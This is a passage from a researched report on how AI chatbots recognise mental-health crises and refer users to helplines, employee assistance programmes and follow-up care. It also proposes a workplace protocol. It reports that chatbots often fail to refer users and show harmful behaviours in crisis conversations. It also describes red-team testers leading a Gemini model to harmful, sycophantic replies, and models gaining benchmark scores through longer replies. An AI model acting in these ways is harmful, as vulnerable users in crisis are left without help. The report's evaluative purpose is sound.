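The companion apps fully recognised the risk in 44% to 58% of conversations, depending on the app or persona. The gap between them and the general models was much wider for crisis referral, where Liao and colleagues put coverage at 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general models. The companion apps therefore often recognised the crisis but didn't refer the user. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more harmful behaviours.

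Recognition by the Character.AI personas also fell, from 62–88% when users had suicidal thoughts to 17–28% when they were planning suicide. The scoring may explain some of this fall. A conversation could not count as fully recognised if the chatbot missed even one message about a plan, and that rule rarely applies at the earlier stage. A single model, GPT-5.4, did all the judging. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used, but that review did not test whether it applied them correctly.

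### Recognised but not fully referred

The most widely reported figure on failure to refer is 35.3%, from DistressBench, a test by the AI data company Scale AI. The headline of a *Time* article by Nix (2026), *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, conveys the general impression, and its summary says that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". Scale AI's paper shows that the figure means something much milder than the share of conversations where the chatbot recognised distress but offered no resource, although it is easy to read it that way.

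Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, most with one or three user messages. They also finalised a list of about ten criteria for a good reply to each conversation. A language model had drafted most of these lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added many of their own. Rein and colleagues ran 25 models on every conversation three times, and a majority vote of three language models determined whether the final reply met each criterion. With criteria weighted by importance, the median model met 82.5% of those for identifying distress, 70.3% of those for resources and 46.0% of those for de-escalation.

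To get the 35.3%, Rein and colleagues took only the conversations where the reply met every identification criterion, 36,337 in all. In 12,824 of these, it missed at least one of the resource criteria. A reply that gave the employee the 988 number but left out a safety step that the clinician wanted would count as a failure. When the researchers examined a random 200 of the failures, they found that:

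- 94.5% offered some route to human help during the conversation, and 82.0% did so in the final reply
- 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service
- 8.0% offered no route adequate to the risk the user had expressed
- 5.5% offered no route at all.

If the sample is representative, the chatbot never offered human help in about 2% of the conversations where it had recognised the crisis, and its final reply offered none in about 6%. That is much closer to the near-universal referral that Nepal and colleagues found. The remaining failures are mostly incomplete referrals, which still matter because a particular user may need the missing step.

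Failing to recognise distress at all may be the bigger problem in this test. Running 25 models three times each on the 713 conversations with both kinds of criteria gives about 53,500 scored conversations, so the reply fell short on identification in roughly a third of them. The 35.3% excludes these conversations. Some of the shortfall may reflect the criteria themselves, because clinicians agreed less about identification than about anything else. They differed over whether a reply has to name the distress or can show understanding through its content.

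Rein and colleagues also tested whether 22 of the models could tell a complete reply from an incomplete one. They showed each model pairs of replies, one that the model had written and that failed a criterion, and one that met it. In 85% of the failures, weighted by importance, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when told the criterion, but did not choose that reply as the better message when not told. On resources, the models explicitly defended the omission in 39.4% of their explanations. This suggests that models leave out referral steps partly because they favour a different kind of reply, though it can't show why they wrote the original one.

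A model can also improve its DistressBench score by writing more. Within a given conversation, longer replies tended to score higher, and adjusting for length moved the top model from first place to seventh. Naming more resources sometimes helps, but a long list can be easy to ignore, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother complained. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for presenting resources in an overwhelming way, so a reply that does well on DistressBench could do worse on VERA-MH.

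### Simulated users and real ones

Four benchmarks use scripted or model-played users, and nobody knows how closely those users resemble people in distress. Clinicians gave mixed ratings to the realism of VERA-MH's users. DistressBench's users follow a fixed script, so they can't become more guarded after a clumsy reply. Transluce did the most to address this, using anonymised patterns from real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to shape its simulated users. But simulation lets researchers test dozens of models with the same user without putting anyone at risk.

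The best evidence from real users comes from the study of Ash. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A language model searched each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it found possible risk that the classifier had not flagged, two psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled disagreements. This review required at least one positive result out of four for the first 10,000 conversations and at least three for the rest.

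The psychologists found that users got crisis resources from either the banner or the chatbot in every conversation with suicide risk and in all but three with self-harm risk. The researchers report these three misses as a false negative rate of 0.38%, which implies that the search model had marked about 790 conversations.

That rate is lower than the true one for two reasons. The psychologists never read conversations that both the search model and the classifier had missed, so the researchers call the rate a lower bound. Some of the 790 conversations also contained no real risk, and counting them makes the three failures a smaller share of the total. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. Users who agree to share their conversations may talk about suicide differently from those who refuse.

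Ash did much worse on published test prompts than in these real conversations. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and the researchers ran them on the chatbot alone, without the classifier that protects Ash's real users, so the gap doesn't show that real users are easier to protect. The result from real conversations is good evidence that a purpose-built tool with two separate triggers can recognise most of the risk that a careful search would find, but the same may not be true of a general assistant or a companion app.

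## How a user is handed to a helpline or employee assistance programme

After a tool detects severe distress, the user still has to reach a person. Some tools leave the user to make contact alone, while others handle most of the steps, and these approaches can fail in different ways.

### Five forms of escalation

The table starts with the form that asks most of the user during the crisis and ends with the one that asks least.

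| Form | What the user must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Printed number | Dial it, wait, explain | The number is out of date or for another country, or the line is closed |
| One-tap call or text | Tap, wait, explain | The link is dead, the phone is offline or the line is busy |
| Live transfer | Agree and stay connected | No counsellor is free, or the connection drops |
| Arranged call-back | Agree, leave a number, answer later | Nobody is on duty, or the call comes too late |
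| Notice to a chosen contact | Nothing, if she set it up earlier | No contact has accepted the role, or the contact misses the message |

Showing the user a phone number or one-tap link is a referral, while a live transfer or call-back is a handoff. Notifying a contact the user has chosen is a looser kind of handoff, because that friend may have no training and still has to get in touch with the user.

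Mental health apps and chatbots sometimes give users the wrong crisis number. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026) cites a survey of 302 mental health apps in which 14 gave crisis numbers that were wrong or didn't work. People had downloaded those 14 apps more than 3.5 million times. Only 15% of the 302 included 988, the US crisis line, though an app without it may list another line that works. Language models can also repeat numbers from old training data. PsyPost reported a test of earlier chatbots in which ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated US hotline number.

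A correct helpline number can still be useless to the user. For example, a tool that guesses location from the internet connection might show an American number to an employee in Manchester if her company routes its traffic through Chicago.

Live transfer would spare the user the most effort in an emergency, but it needs a crisis line that accepts transfers and has a counsellor available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention live transfers on the pages where they describe their crisis support.

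### Helplines in six apps

Knysh and Pohrebniak also designed a 65-point scale for crisis support and used it to rate six AI mental health apps on iPhones in December 2025 and January 2026. They and a third clinical psychologist created accounts, searched the menus, typed scripted statements of distress and tried every helpline link. The three psychologists' total scores agreed closely.

Up to 13 of the points are for helplines and emergency services, based on criteria such as how many lines the app lists, whether one tap starts a call and whether the app shows opening hours. Wysa scored 6.0, Ash 5.0, Earkick 3.3, Youper 3.0, Flourish 2.3 and Replika 2.0.

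Wysa offered one-tap dialling, two helplines and the emergency number 112. Ash sent users to Find a Helpline, an outside directory that shows which lines are open, so its crisis support depended on that site working. Youper put shortened web links in the chat. Some did nothing when the raters tapped them, one led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines, and another set off a browser security warning. None of the six apps made its crisis resources available offline or stored a friend's phone number for quick dialling.

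The dead links are the most worrying result because they would count as failures on any scale. The scores are more debatable. An app with a single working button for 988 would lose points for listing only one line, although that might be all an American user needs. The scale also doesn't check whether the numbers are correct. Knysh and Pohrebniak write that all six apps made users go through the chat to reach crisis resources, which seems inconsistent with their finding that two taps were enough in Wysa. Pohrebniak works for Elomia Health, a company in the same market. The audit covered consumer apps, so a workplace version with a built-in EAP could score differently.

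### UCSF Cope

UCSF Cope, the university staff programme mentioned earlier, gave employees a route from a chatbot to a clinic. Jackson-Triche, Vetal and colleagues (2023), in *Meeting the Behavioral Health Needs of Health Care Workers During COVID-19*, describe how it worked. Employees reached the chatbot by text message, a code on a poster or screensaver, or a web link. It asked simple multiple-choice questions in roughly this order:

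1. Do you work or train at UCSF, and are you over 18?
2. Are you having thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming others?
3. Are you or a child in an unsafe situation?
4. Is your main concern alcohol or other substances?
5. Do you have any of these feelings or symptoms, such as hopelessness, panic or trouble sleeping?
6. Have you had a psychiatric diagnosis, and do you have a clinician you can see?
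7. Would you like clinical services through UCSF?
8. Is there anything else you want to discuss, and would you like online resources?

The chatbot asked the urgent questions first, so a suicidal employee who soon gave up on the chat would still have seen where to get help. If an employee reported a danger, the chatbot told her to call 911 or go to the nearest emergency room, and gave her a link to find the emergency room's number and address. It also listed hotlines for suicide, child endangerment and domestic violence. Employees who wanted treatment for substance use got the number of a 24-hour addiction service.

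An employee with moderate to severe symptoms could leave her contact details for a navigator, an unlicensed staff member who helps people find and book care. The navigator aimed to call within 48 hours, and could then refer her to emergency services, her own clinician, the Cope clinic or self-help material. The navigator could arrange a video appointment within 14 days for those who needed the clinic. Employees with milder symptoms went to a self-help website. When someone's answers were inconsistent, the chatbot chose the more intensive option.

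Between April 2020 and May 2022, 3,785 of the university's 34,790 employees (10.9%) used the chatbot. It didn't record identities, so that count may include some employees more than once. It referred 89 people to 911, 62 of them for thoughts of suicide and 27 because they or a child were in danger. Of the 1,783 who reported any distress, 708 (39.7%) asked for in-person services, which here mostly meant video appointments. 630 of the 708 left contact details.

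The share of users who would have accepted help was probably higher than 39.7%. Jackson-Triche and colleagues also compare requests from people who already had a clinician with requests from those who didn't, but this comparison covers only 1,219 people, about 59% of whom wanted services. Many of the other distressed users may have left the chat before reaching the question, so offering a call earlier might have produced more requests.

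The paper gives 48 hours and 14 days as goals and doesn't report how often the staff met them.

### Matching the response to the danger

Cope offered a handoff to employees with moderate to severe symptoms but only a referral to those with suicidal thoughts. This is partly justified because a call two days later is no use in an emergency. But the chatbot asked about any thoughts of suicide or self-harm, so it would also have told an employee with a passing thought to call 911. She might reasonably have ignored the advice, and Cope could not have followed up because it didn't know who she was.

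MindSpot, an Australian online clinic for anxiety and depression, both referred suicidal users to crisis services and handed them to a therapist. *Procedures for risk management and a review of crisis referrals* (Nielssen, Dear and colleagues, 2015) covers 9,061 people who completed the clinic's questionnaires in the year to June 2014. The clinic immediately showed contact details for crisis services to anyone who disclosed suicidal thoughts or plans. A therapist then phoned them as soon as possible to ask about plans, past attempts and immediate safety. The terms of use warned that therapists would phone, so they called even people who had asked to be contacted only by email.

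Among the 9,061 patients, 2,366 had thought about suicide and 213 had a plan or intended to act. Therapists judged that only 51 needed urgent care. They called the police in three of those cases and an ambulance in another, and a therapist stayed on the phone until the ambulance arrived. For nearly all the others, staff found a local service and confirmed that it had received a written summary. In most cases, they also confirmed that the service had contacted the patient.

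A rule as broad as Cope's could have sent all 2,366 people to emergency services, about 46 times as many as the therapists referred. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because MindSpot asked about suicidal thoughts in the past year and Cope asked about current ones. The figures still suggest that most people who disclose suicidal thoughts need to talk to a trained person before anyone sends an ambulance.

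Each urgent referral took about three hours of a therapist's time, or roughly 150 hours over the year, not counting calls to people who turned out not to need one. MindSpot was open only from 8 am to 8 pm, Monday to Saturday, so someone who disclosed late on Saturday had only the on-screen contacts until Monday. Nielssen and colleagues show that a remote service can complete handoffs across a large country. Refusals were rare, and 47 of the 51 assured the therapist that they would not act immediately and would accept urgent referral. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't show that the calls saved lives.

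### Routing to the employee assistance programme

Before a vendor can route employees to an employee assistance programme (EAP), the employer has to supply the programme's details for each country, its opening hours, the languages it offers and who is eligible. The employer also has to find out whether the EAP will accept a live transfer or a request to call an employee back. The vendor then decides which triggers lead to the EAP and which lead to a crisis line.

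Wysa tells employers that its chatbot can help staff find the right service among the benefits the company offers. On the same page, it warns that the chatbot is not designed for crises and that users should contact a suicide hotline in an emergency. An employer that made its employee assistance programme the only referral destination would therefore go against Wysa's advice.

The EAP is the wrong first destination in at least three situations:

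- The employee is in immediate danger. She needs emergency services or a crisis line.
- The EAP is closed. Much of the demand seems to come outside business hours, so the tool should check the time before it shows the number.
- The employer is the cause. Someone whose manager is bullying her may not trust a service that the company pays for, so the tool should also show her one that has no connection with her work.

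Contractors and agency workers may use the same chat tool as employees but not be eligible for the employee assistance programme. The tool can avoid turning them away by always showing a public crisis line as well.

### What the employer can see

A handoff usually requires a name and a phone number, which an employee may not want to give to anything connected with her job. Staff had worried that their employer would learn of a mental health problem, so Cope's chatbot recorded no names, departments or job roles. When an employee asked for a navigator, Cope moved her to a separate, confidential process that recorded her details only in the medical centre's electronic records. Most employers would have no access to such records, but this employer was also the healthcare provider, so staff had to trust its access controls.

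Jackson-Triche and colleagues write that if users had not been anonymous, they would have designed further support for people who had symptoms but didn't request an appointment.

Employers can learn a good deal about their staff's mental health without seeing names. *Chatbot-Based Assessment of Employees' Mental Health* (Hungerbuehler, Daley and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of the chatbot Viki at a Brazilian industrial plant with 120 employees. Viki gave them questionnaires on depression, anxiety, stress and burnout, and referred anyone at serious risk to a care network or emergency services. Management saw only grouped results, and the system merged departments of fewer than eight people into larger groups.

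This protects employees less than it seems to. The response rate was 64%, so a department of eight would have had about five respondents. Managers could also follow the results in real time on a dashboard, so one who checked it before and after an employee finished could have worked out her category. A single report at the end, with a minimum number of respondents per group, would prevent this.

Referral counts need even more protection because they are so small. If a monthly report shows one crisis referral in a team of 12, colleagues may guess who it was. Yearly totals for the whole company are enough for an employer to judge whether the tool works.

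### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do now

All three companies offer one-tap referral in their consumer apps. When OpenAI's systems detect possible distress, ChatGPT may show a short message, such as "Help is available", with local helplines that the user can contact in one click. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says OpenAI chooses these helplines by location with help from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis lines. If a line is busy, the page suggests that the user keep trying and use text or chat in the meantime.

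ChatGPT also has a feature called Trusted Contact, which can alert a friend or relative. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the person invited to be the contact has a week to accept. When the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways the user could start a conversation with that person. Human reviewers check the case and aim to finish in under an hour.

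This is much faster than Cope's 48 hours, but someone who first looks for the feature during a crisis may not find it, or may find that it can't help her in time. Chatterjee (2026) warns in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up may be challenging for someone in crisis. OpenAI also doesn't enable it in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, so an employee who confides in her company's ChatGPT account has no Trusted Contact there.

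ThroughLine also supplies the helplines in Claude's banner. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner may also offer a safety plan, which is a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The non-profit Koko provides the tool, which takes about five minutes and needs no account. Users can fill it in while waiting for a counsellor.

After the banner has appeared, it doesn't return for about two hours. This spares people who are writing fiction or talking about a past crisis from seeing it repeatedly, but someone who dismisses it and then gets worse depends on the model to recommend help again. The Claude models rarely did so in the scripted tests by Nepal and colleagues. Common Sense Media (2026) was more favourable in March, reporting that Claude offers a call or text to 988 directly from the platform and "holds firm even when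 users push back". Both results could be right, because the two tests used different versions of Claude and Nepal and colleagues tested it outside the app.

In *An update on our mental health work*, Bell and Richardson (2026) announced a one-touch panel in Google's Gemini that lets a user call, text or chat with a hotline, or visit its website. Once the panel appears, the option stays available for the rest of the conversation. That seems better for users who aren't ready at first, because they can return to it without asking. Google also promised $30 million over three years to help crisis lines expand, which addresses a shortage of people to answer that an interface can't fix.

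OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they don't share conversations with helplines. This protects users' privacy, but a person who has just written a long account of her despair has to repeat it to a stranger. A chatbot could offer to write a short summary for her to read out or paste into a text.

### Whether the chat stays open

After making a referral, a chatbot can end the conversation or continue it until the user reaches someone. The argument for ending it is that the user may otherwise keep talking to the chatbot instead of calling the person they should. Sophie Rottenberg's mother suspects that something like this happened to her daughter.

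A longer conversation also gives a model more chances to go wrong. Rein and colleagues published 20 test conversations, each of roughly 40 exchanges, in which trained testers tried to make a small Gemini model behave harmfully. They succeeded in 18, most often because the model told the user what they wanted to hear. Since the testers were trying to cause failures, that rate is weak evidence of how often the model would fail with ordinary users. In the main benchmark, the 25 models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single exchanges and 68.5% in conversations with several user messages, though the longer conversations may simply have been harder.

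A chatbot that continues the conversation after giving a helpline number can offer another route if the user finds the line busy, gets a recorded message or loses her nerve. Ending the chat right after she has disclosed her distress could also feel like a rejection. Clinicians who scored chatbots for Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* included an invitation to continue among five elements of a minimally adequate response. Anthropic likewise designs Claude to remain supportive while encouraging users to contact people, and argues that reducing isolation and making someone feel heard help to stabilise a crisis. These are expert opinions, and neither source compares users whose chat ended with users whose chat continued.

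It seems better for the chatbot to stay in the conversation, mainly because leaving someone alone in a crisis could cause immediate and irreversible harm, whereas a company can reduce the risks of a long chat. The company can restrict the chatbot to a few tasks, such as asking about safety, helping the user decide what to say, and checking whether she has got through. The chatbot should refuse to go back to drafting her report as if nothing had happened.

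The route to help also has to stay visible. Rein and colleagues found that in 21% of incomplete referrals from longer conversations, the chatbot had offered a route earlier but left it out of its last reply. A fixed button solves this without making the chatbot repeat the number in every message.

### A protocol for a workplace tool

Follow-up by a person has some of the strongest evidence of anything a workplace tool could add to a referral. Knysh and Pohrebniak describe a study of 1,640 emergency patients at US Veterans Affairs hospitals, some of whom made a safety plan with staff and then received follow-up calls. Over six months, those patients were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour than patients who received the usual care, and about twice as likely to attend an outpatient appointment. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed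 in other ways. The result also doesn't show that a plan made alone with an app would work as well.

The protocol below combines that evidence with the practices described above.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Before launch and every month afterwards, staff test every number and link for each country where employees work. The app also stores the numbers for offline use. | Evidence that numbers and links fail. The monthly interval is judgement. |
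| 2. At sign-up, the tool explains what the employer can see and when a person might phone. It asks for a phone number and permission to use it. | MindSpot's experience with clear terms of use. Making the number optional is judgement. |
| 3. When an employee discloses suicidal thoughts, the tool immediately shows a button to call or text a local crisis line. | Fairly good evidence that callers feel better by the end of a call. Showing the button before asking questions is judgement. |
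| 4. The tool asks whether she is in immediate danger. If she says yes, it adds the emergency number. If she doesn't answer, it does not assume that she is safe. | MindSpot's finding that few people with suicidal thoughts need urgent care. The handling of silence is judgement. |
| 5. During staffed hours, it offers a call from a trained person within an hour. At other times, it says that nobody can call yet and points to the crisis line. | MindSpot's evidence that such calls are feasible. The one-hour limit is judgement. |
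| 6. It continues the conversation, keeps the button in view and asks whether she got through. If she didn't, it suggests another line. | Judgement. |
| 7. When the immediate danger has passed, it offers the EAP and at least one service unconnected with the employer. | Judgement. |
| 8. If she agrees, a trained person phones within a few days and makes a safety plan with her. | Non-randomised evidence from hospitals. The timing is judgement. |
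| 9. The operator records separately whether the tool showed the button, whether she tapped it and whether anyone confirmed contact. The employer receives only yearly company-wide totals. | Judgement. |

The calls in steps 5 and 8 cost the most, and a small employer is unlikely to have anyone qualified to make them. It could pay its EAP to make the calls under a contract that sets a response time and forbids the EAP to pass on names. If it can't afford this, the tool shouldn't offer a call-back, because an employee who waits for a call that never comes may be worse off than one who was given only the crisis line's number.

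## How many referred users reach human help

An employee may never speak to anyone, even when a tool shows her the right number with a working button. Reports on these tools often describe what happens next in a single word, such as "uptake" or "engagement", which can refer to very different events.

### Four counts

| Count | Who can record it | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Referral shown | The tool's operator | Whether the user read it |
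| Link opened | The operator | Whether she went on to call or text |
| Service contacted | The service, or the user if someone asks her | Whether anyone answered |
| Help received | The service, or the user if someone asks her | Whether it helped |

An operator can count referrals and opened links on its own. To find out whether a referred user contacted a service, it has to ask the user or get the service's records, but crisis lines often don't know who is contacting them.

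The number of people who reach a helpline can be much smaller than the number referred to it. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website, which about 3,800 people complete each month. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of them, or roughly 2,700 people, score in the severe range. Fewer than 10% of test-takers, at most 380 people, go on to the page about contacting the helpline, and that figure doesn't show how many then contact it. The test-takers had found a suicide prevention website by themselves, yet most still didn't look up how to talk to someone.

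### Answering the reasons for not calling

Researchers have tried to narrow this gap with a short automated exchange they call a barrier reduction intervention. It prompts users to say why they might not contact a crisis line, then responds to the reason they give.

The most encouraging result comes from Koko, which now supplies the safety plan tool in Claude's banner. In 2017 it ran an anonymous app where people posted about stressful situations and other users replied. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes a trial that randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. Both versions showed a list of crisis services to the 1,580 people whose posts seemed to signal a crisis. The ordinary version then let them carry on. The extended version asked how likely they were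 to try the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common worries with a brief reply to each. For example, someone who feared a visit from the police could read that fewer than 1% of calls lead to an emergency rescue.

Users most often picked the worry "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police called (42.5%) and having thoughts too intense to share (30.7%).

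Some hours later the app asked everyone, "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" Among those who answered, 48.9% of people with the extended version said yes, compared with 39.8% of those with the ordinary one. Later papers cite this difference of nine percentage points as a 23% increase, which is the relative figure.

But only 41.3% of the 1,580 answered. If none of the others used a service, the share who did would be 20.5% with the extended version and 16.1% with the ordinary one. The relative increase would hardly change, but the absolute gain would fall to about four points. The app would need to show the extended version to 23 people, instead of 11, for one more person to use a service. The level of use is even less certain than the gain. With the ordinary version, 130 of 805 people reported using a service and 478 never answered, so the true share could be anywhere from 16%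 to 76%.

It is also unclear what respondents took "try" to mean. About 41% of those who had told the app they weren't in crisis still reported trying a resource. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of them had denied a real crisis, but others may have opened a link just to see what it was. For more than two-fifths of the people who reported use, the data don't show which service they used. The result therefore probably mixes opened links with contacted services. Morris co-founded Koko, but the study's random assignment and its reporting of missing data make the result easier to trust than most company figures.

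The Dutch trial was larger at follow-up and found no such effect on behaviour. Van der Burgt and colleagues recruited 1,222 people who scored in the severe range on 113's self-test and did not say they were very likely to contact the helpline. All participants chose a reason for their reluctance. Half then read general advice, and the other half read a message about the reason they had chosen, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. On the last screen, participants chose between a button that led to the helpline and one that let them leave.

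Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those shown the tailored message pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of those shown the general advice. Chance could easily explain the difference. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about four, so a rise as large as the nine points among Koko's respondents is unlikely here. People who read the tailored message rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 versus 2.55 on a five-point scale). The helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they contacted it.

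The most common reason for reluctance, which 27% chose, was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough". All of these people had just scored in the severe range for suicidal thoughts. Some of the people who most need to call may therefore ignore a chatbot that says "if this is an emergency, call this number".

### ResourceBot

Two of the three researchers behind the Koko trial later helped to adapt its messages for people who report suicidal thoughts repeatedly. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, followed 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Participants answered short surveys on their phones several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment (EMA). For two weeks, the app sent ResourceBot, at most once a day, when someone rated their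 intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. ResourceBot asked whether they were having a hard time, offered crisis services and responded to their reasons for not using them.

The app sent ResourceBot 221 times to 36 people, who answered it 192 times (87%). An hour later, the app asked whether they had used a crisis service. In 165 replies, nobody said yes. The most common reasons people gave were that it wouldn't have helped (46%) or that they had handled things on their own (42%). In separate daily surveys over the two weeks, three people each reported using a crisis resource once. One had attended a group therapy session, and another couldn't remember what they had used.

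The 87% answer rate is a weak measure of engagement because it counts any submitted response, including one that skipped most of the questions. The person chose which kind of service to see in only 100 of the 192 exchanges. Participants also selected a service 199 times from a permanent list of crisis services in the app. A vendor could report those 199 views as "resource use", although the surveys recorded only three actual uses.

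The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ResourceBot made any difference. It was also small. Even if all 35 people who answered ResourceBot had replied to a follow-up, finding no users among them would be compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things at different times. Koko's users reported what they had "tried", typically about 11 hours after seeing the list. The Dutch trial recorded a button press at the end of a session that lasted a few minutes, and ResourceBot asked users after one hour. Someone who texted a crisis line later that evening would be counted in the Koko trial but not in the Dutch one. ResourceBot would record that contact only in its daily survey.

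The comparison groups also differed. Only users of Koko's extended version had to say how likely they were to seek help. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this question alone may have changed what people did, and they found that users who read more of the replies were no more likely to use a service. In the Dutch trial, both groups answered the same question and chose a reason. If thinking about their reluctance helps people, both groups would have benefited and the trial would have shown no difference between them. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

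The participants also had different experiences of crisis lines. The messages are meant to correct misconceptions, such as the belief that a call always brings the police. A third of ResourceBot's participants had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5 on average. Callers tend to feel better by the end of a call, but someone who found the service useless does not have a misconception that a short message can correct. Other help, such as a safety plan or a friend, may suit her better.

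The trials modestly support asking a reluctant user what is stopping her. The question adds little burden, since Koko's design let people who were already willing go straight to the services. But the wording of the reply may matter less than the layout of the screen. In the Dutch trial, 22% of participants chose the helpline, even when everyone who dropped out is counted as not pressing the button. That is well above the usual share on 113's website, although the trial had excluded the people who were most eager to call. Volunteers for a study may be more cooperative than other visitors, but a final screen with only two choices probably helped.

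Users also seem to prefer texting to calling. ResourceBot's participants asked to see text services 81 times and phone services 19 times, and Koko's users named a text line at least three times as often as a suicide hotline. A tool that offers only a number to call is therefore likely to lose people who would have texted.

### Suggesting a professional or a friend

These trials tested purpose-built messages. Varadarajan and colleagues provide evidence on ordinary chatbots from a survey of 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support. All had recent mental health problems, and 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

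Of the 15 chatbot behaviours in the survey, chatbots most reliably performed suggesting professional or crisis support. Participants approved of it almost unanimously, and 89.1% had encountered it. Yet it had no detectable association with contacting a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association). Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00). It was also more closely associated with contacting a professional than suggesting a professional was.

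The survey can't establish that professional referrals are ineffective or that chatbots should recommend friends instead. The 95% confidence interval for professional referral runs from 0.66 to 1.86, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit or some harm. Chatbots may also recommend professionals most often to people who keep refusing to see one, which would hide a real benefit. An employee who tells a chatbot about her sister is more likely to be asked "could you talk to your sister?" and more likely to have a sister she can talk to, which would produce an association even if the suggestion had no effect.

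The survey also asked people to recall a whole year of conversations. They may have forgotten referrals, especially ones they ignored, or remembered contacting someone after a chat when they had done so before it. Nearly half were already in therapy, so some of the contacts they reported may have been regular appointments. Being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional, with an odds ratio of 2.33.

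Even so, there is good reason for a chatbot to mention friends and family as well as a crisis line. The most common reason participants gave for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden or worry another person (62.4%), while 30.7% said professional help was unaffordable. Someone who worries about being a burden already knows that help exists. A chatbot might be more useful if it helped them write a short message to someone they trust, as Varadarajan and colleagues suggest. It would first have to ask whether that person is safe to talk to.

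### What people at higher risk prefer

The same survey asked participants to rank six possible replies to a statement of suicidal thoughts. Three kept the conversation going or adapted to the user, and three offered resources or a connection to a person. Varadarajan and colleagues turned the rankings into a score from −3, for someone who always preferred conversation, to +3, for someone who always preferred resources or a handoff.

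The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The people for whom a handoff matters most were the least keen on it, but their score near zero means that on average they ranked the two kinds of reply about equally, not that they rejected help. Overall, participants gave the best ranking to a reply that acknowledges the user and then shows standard crisis resources. They were divided on an immediate connection to a person, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

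Participants were answering a hypothetical question, and people in a crisis might choose differently. Some had practical reasons for caution. One feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. A phone number alone wouldn't solve that problem, but a counsellor might by helping to arrange care for him. The findings support asking users before starting a handoff and explaining clearly what will happen.

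### Two workplace programmes

Employers have more control over what happens after a referral because they pay for the service that receives it. Two workplace programmes have published figures, though neither used an AI chatbot.

Johns Hopkins Balance is an online questionnaire of 48 questions, followed by a phone consultation with a mental health practitioner called a Care Concierge. Woodard, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *A population health approach to workplace mental health*, followed its first six months at a large American health services company, up to March 2020:

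| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Offered the programme | 56,442 |
| Completed the questionnaire | 8,731 |
| Scored at moderate risk or higher | 4,644 |
| Spoke to a Care Concierge | 418 |

Only 9% of the people at risk had a consultation. Not everyone at risk was in crisis, and about a quarter were already seeing a professional, so many of the other 91% may not have needed one. The consultation itself counts as human help, because the practitioner offered support during the call and spent an average of two and a half hours on each person's case. At UCSF Cope, about 40% of distressed users asked for care, but some of them may not have received it.

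Of the 418 people, 215 booked the consultation themselves, and another 192 booked after a practitioner emailed or phoned them. Some of those 192 might have booked anyway, but a programme that only displayed a booking link would probably have reached fewer people.

A single "uptake" figure can lead readers to overestimate how many people used counselling. Woodard and colleagues report that 60.3% of the 418 people with a recommendation, or about 250, used at least one. Most of what they used was advice on emotional wellbeing, which 67.8% of its recipients used. Practitioners recommended a short-term provider, such as a counsellor from the employee assistance programme (EAP), to 55.3% of the 418, but only 11.7% of those, about 27 people, are on record as using one. The true number is probably higher, because the programme learned about appointments only if users or providers chose to report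 them.

Employees at risk were less likely to have a consultation if they had had a financial crisis in the past six months, with about three-quarters of the odds of the others. A referral that mentioned the EAP's help with debt might appeal to them more than one that mentions only mental health.

The other programme, Sibly, let employees text trained human coaches at any hour. AI suggested next steps to the coaches, but people wrote the messages. *AI-Enabled, Text-Based Health Coaching and Navigation for Employees to Support Health Outcomes* (Wilbourne, 2025) reports the result of referral in two ways. According to the abstract, 47 of 77 referred users (61%) engaged with other benefits their employer offered. According to the results section, 46 of 77 people referred to their EAP enrolled in it. The one-person difference is trivial, but "engaged" and "enrolled" don't mean the same thing,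 and neither shows that anyone attended a session.

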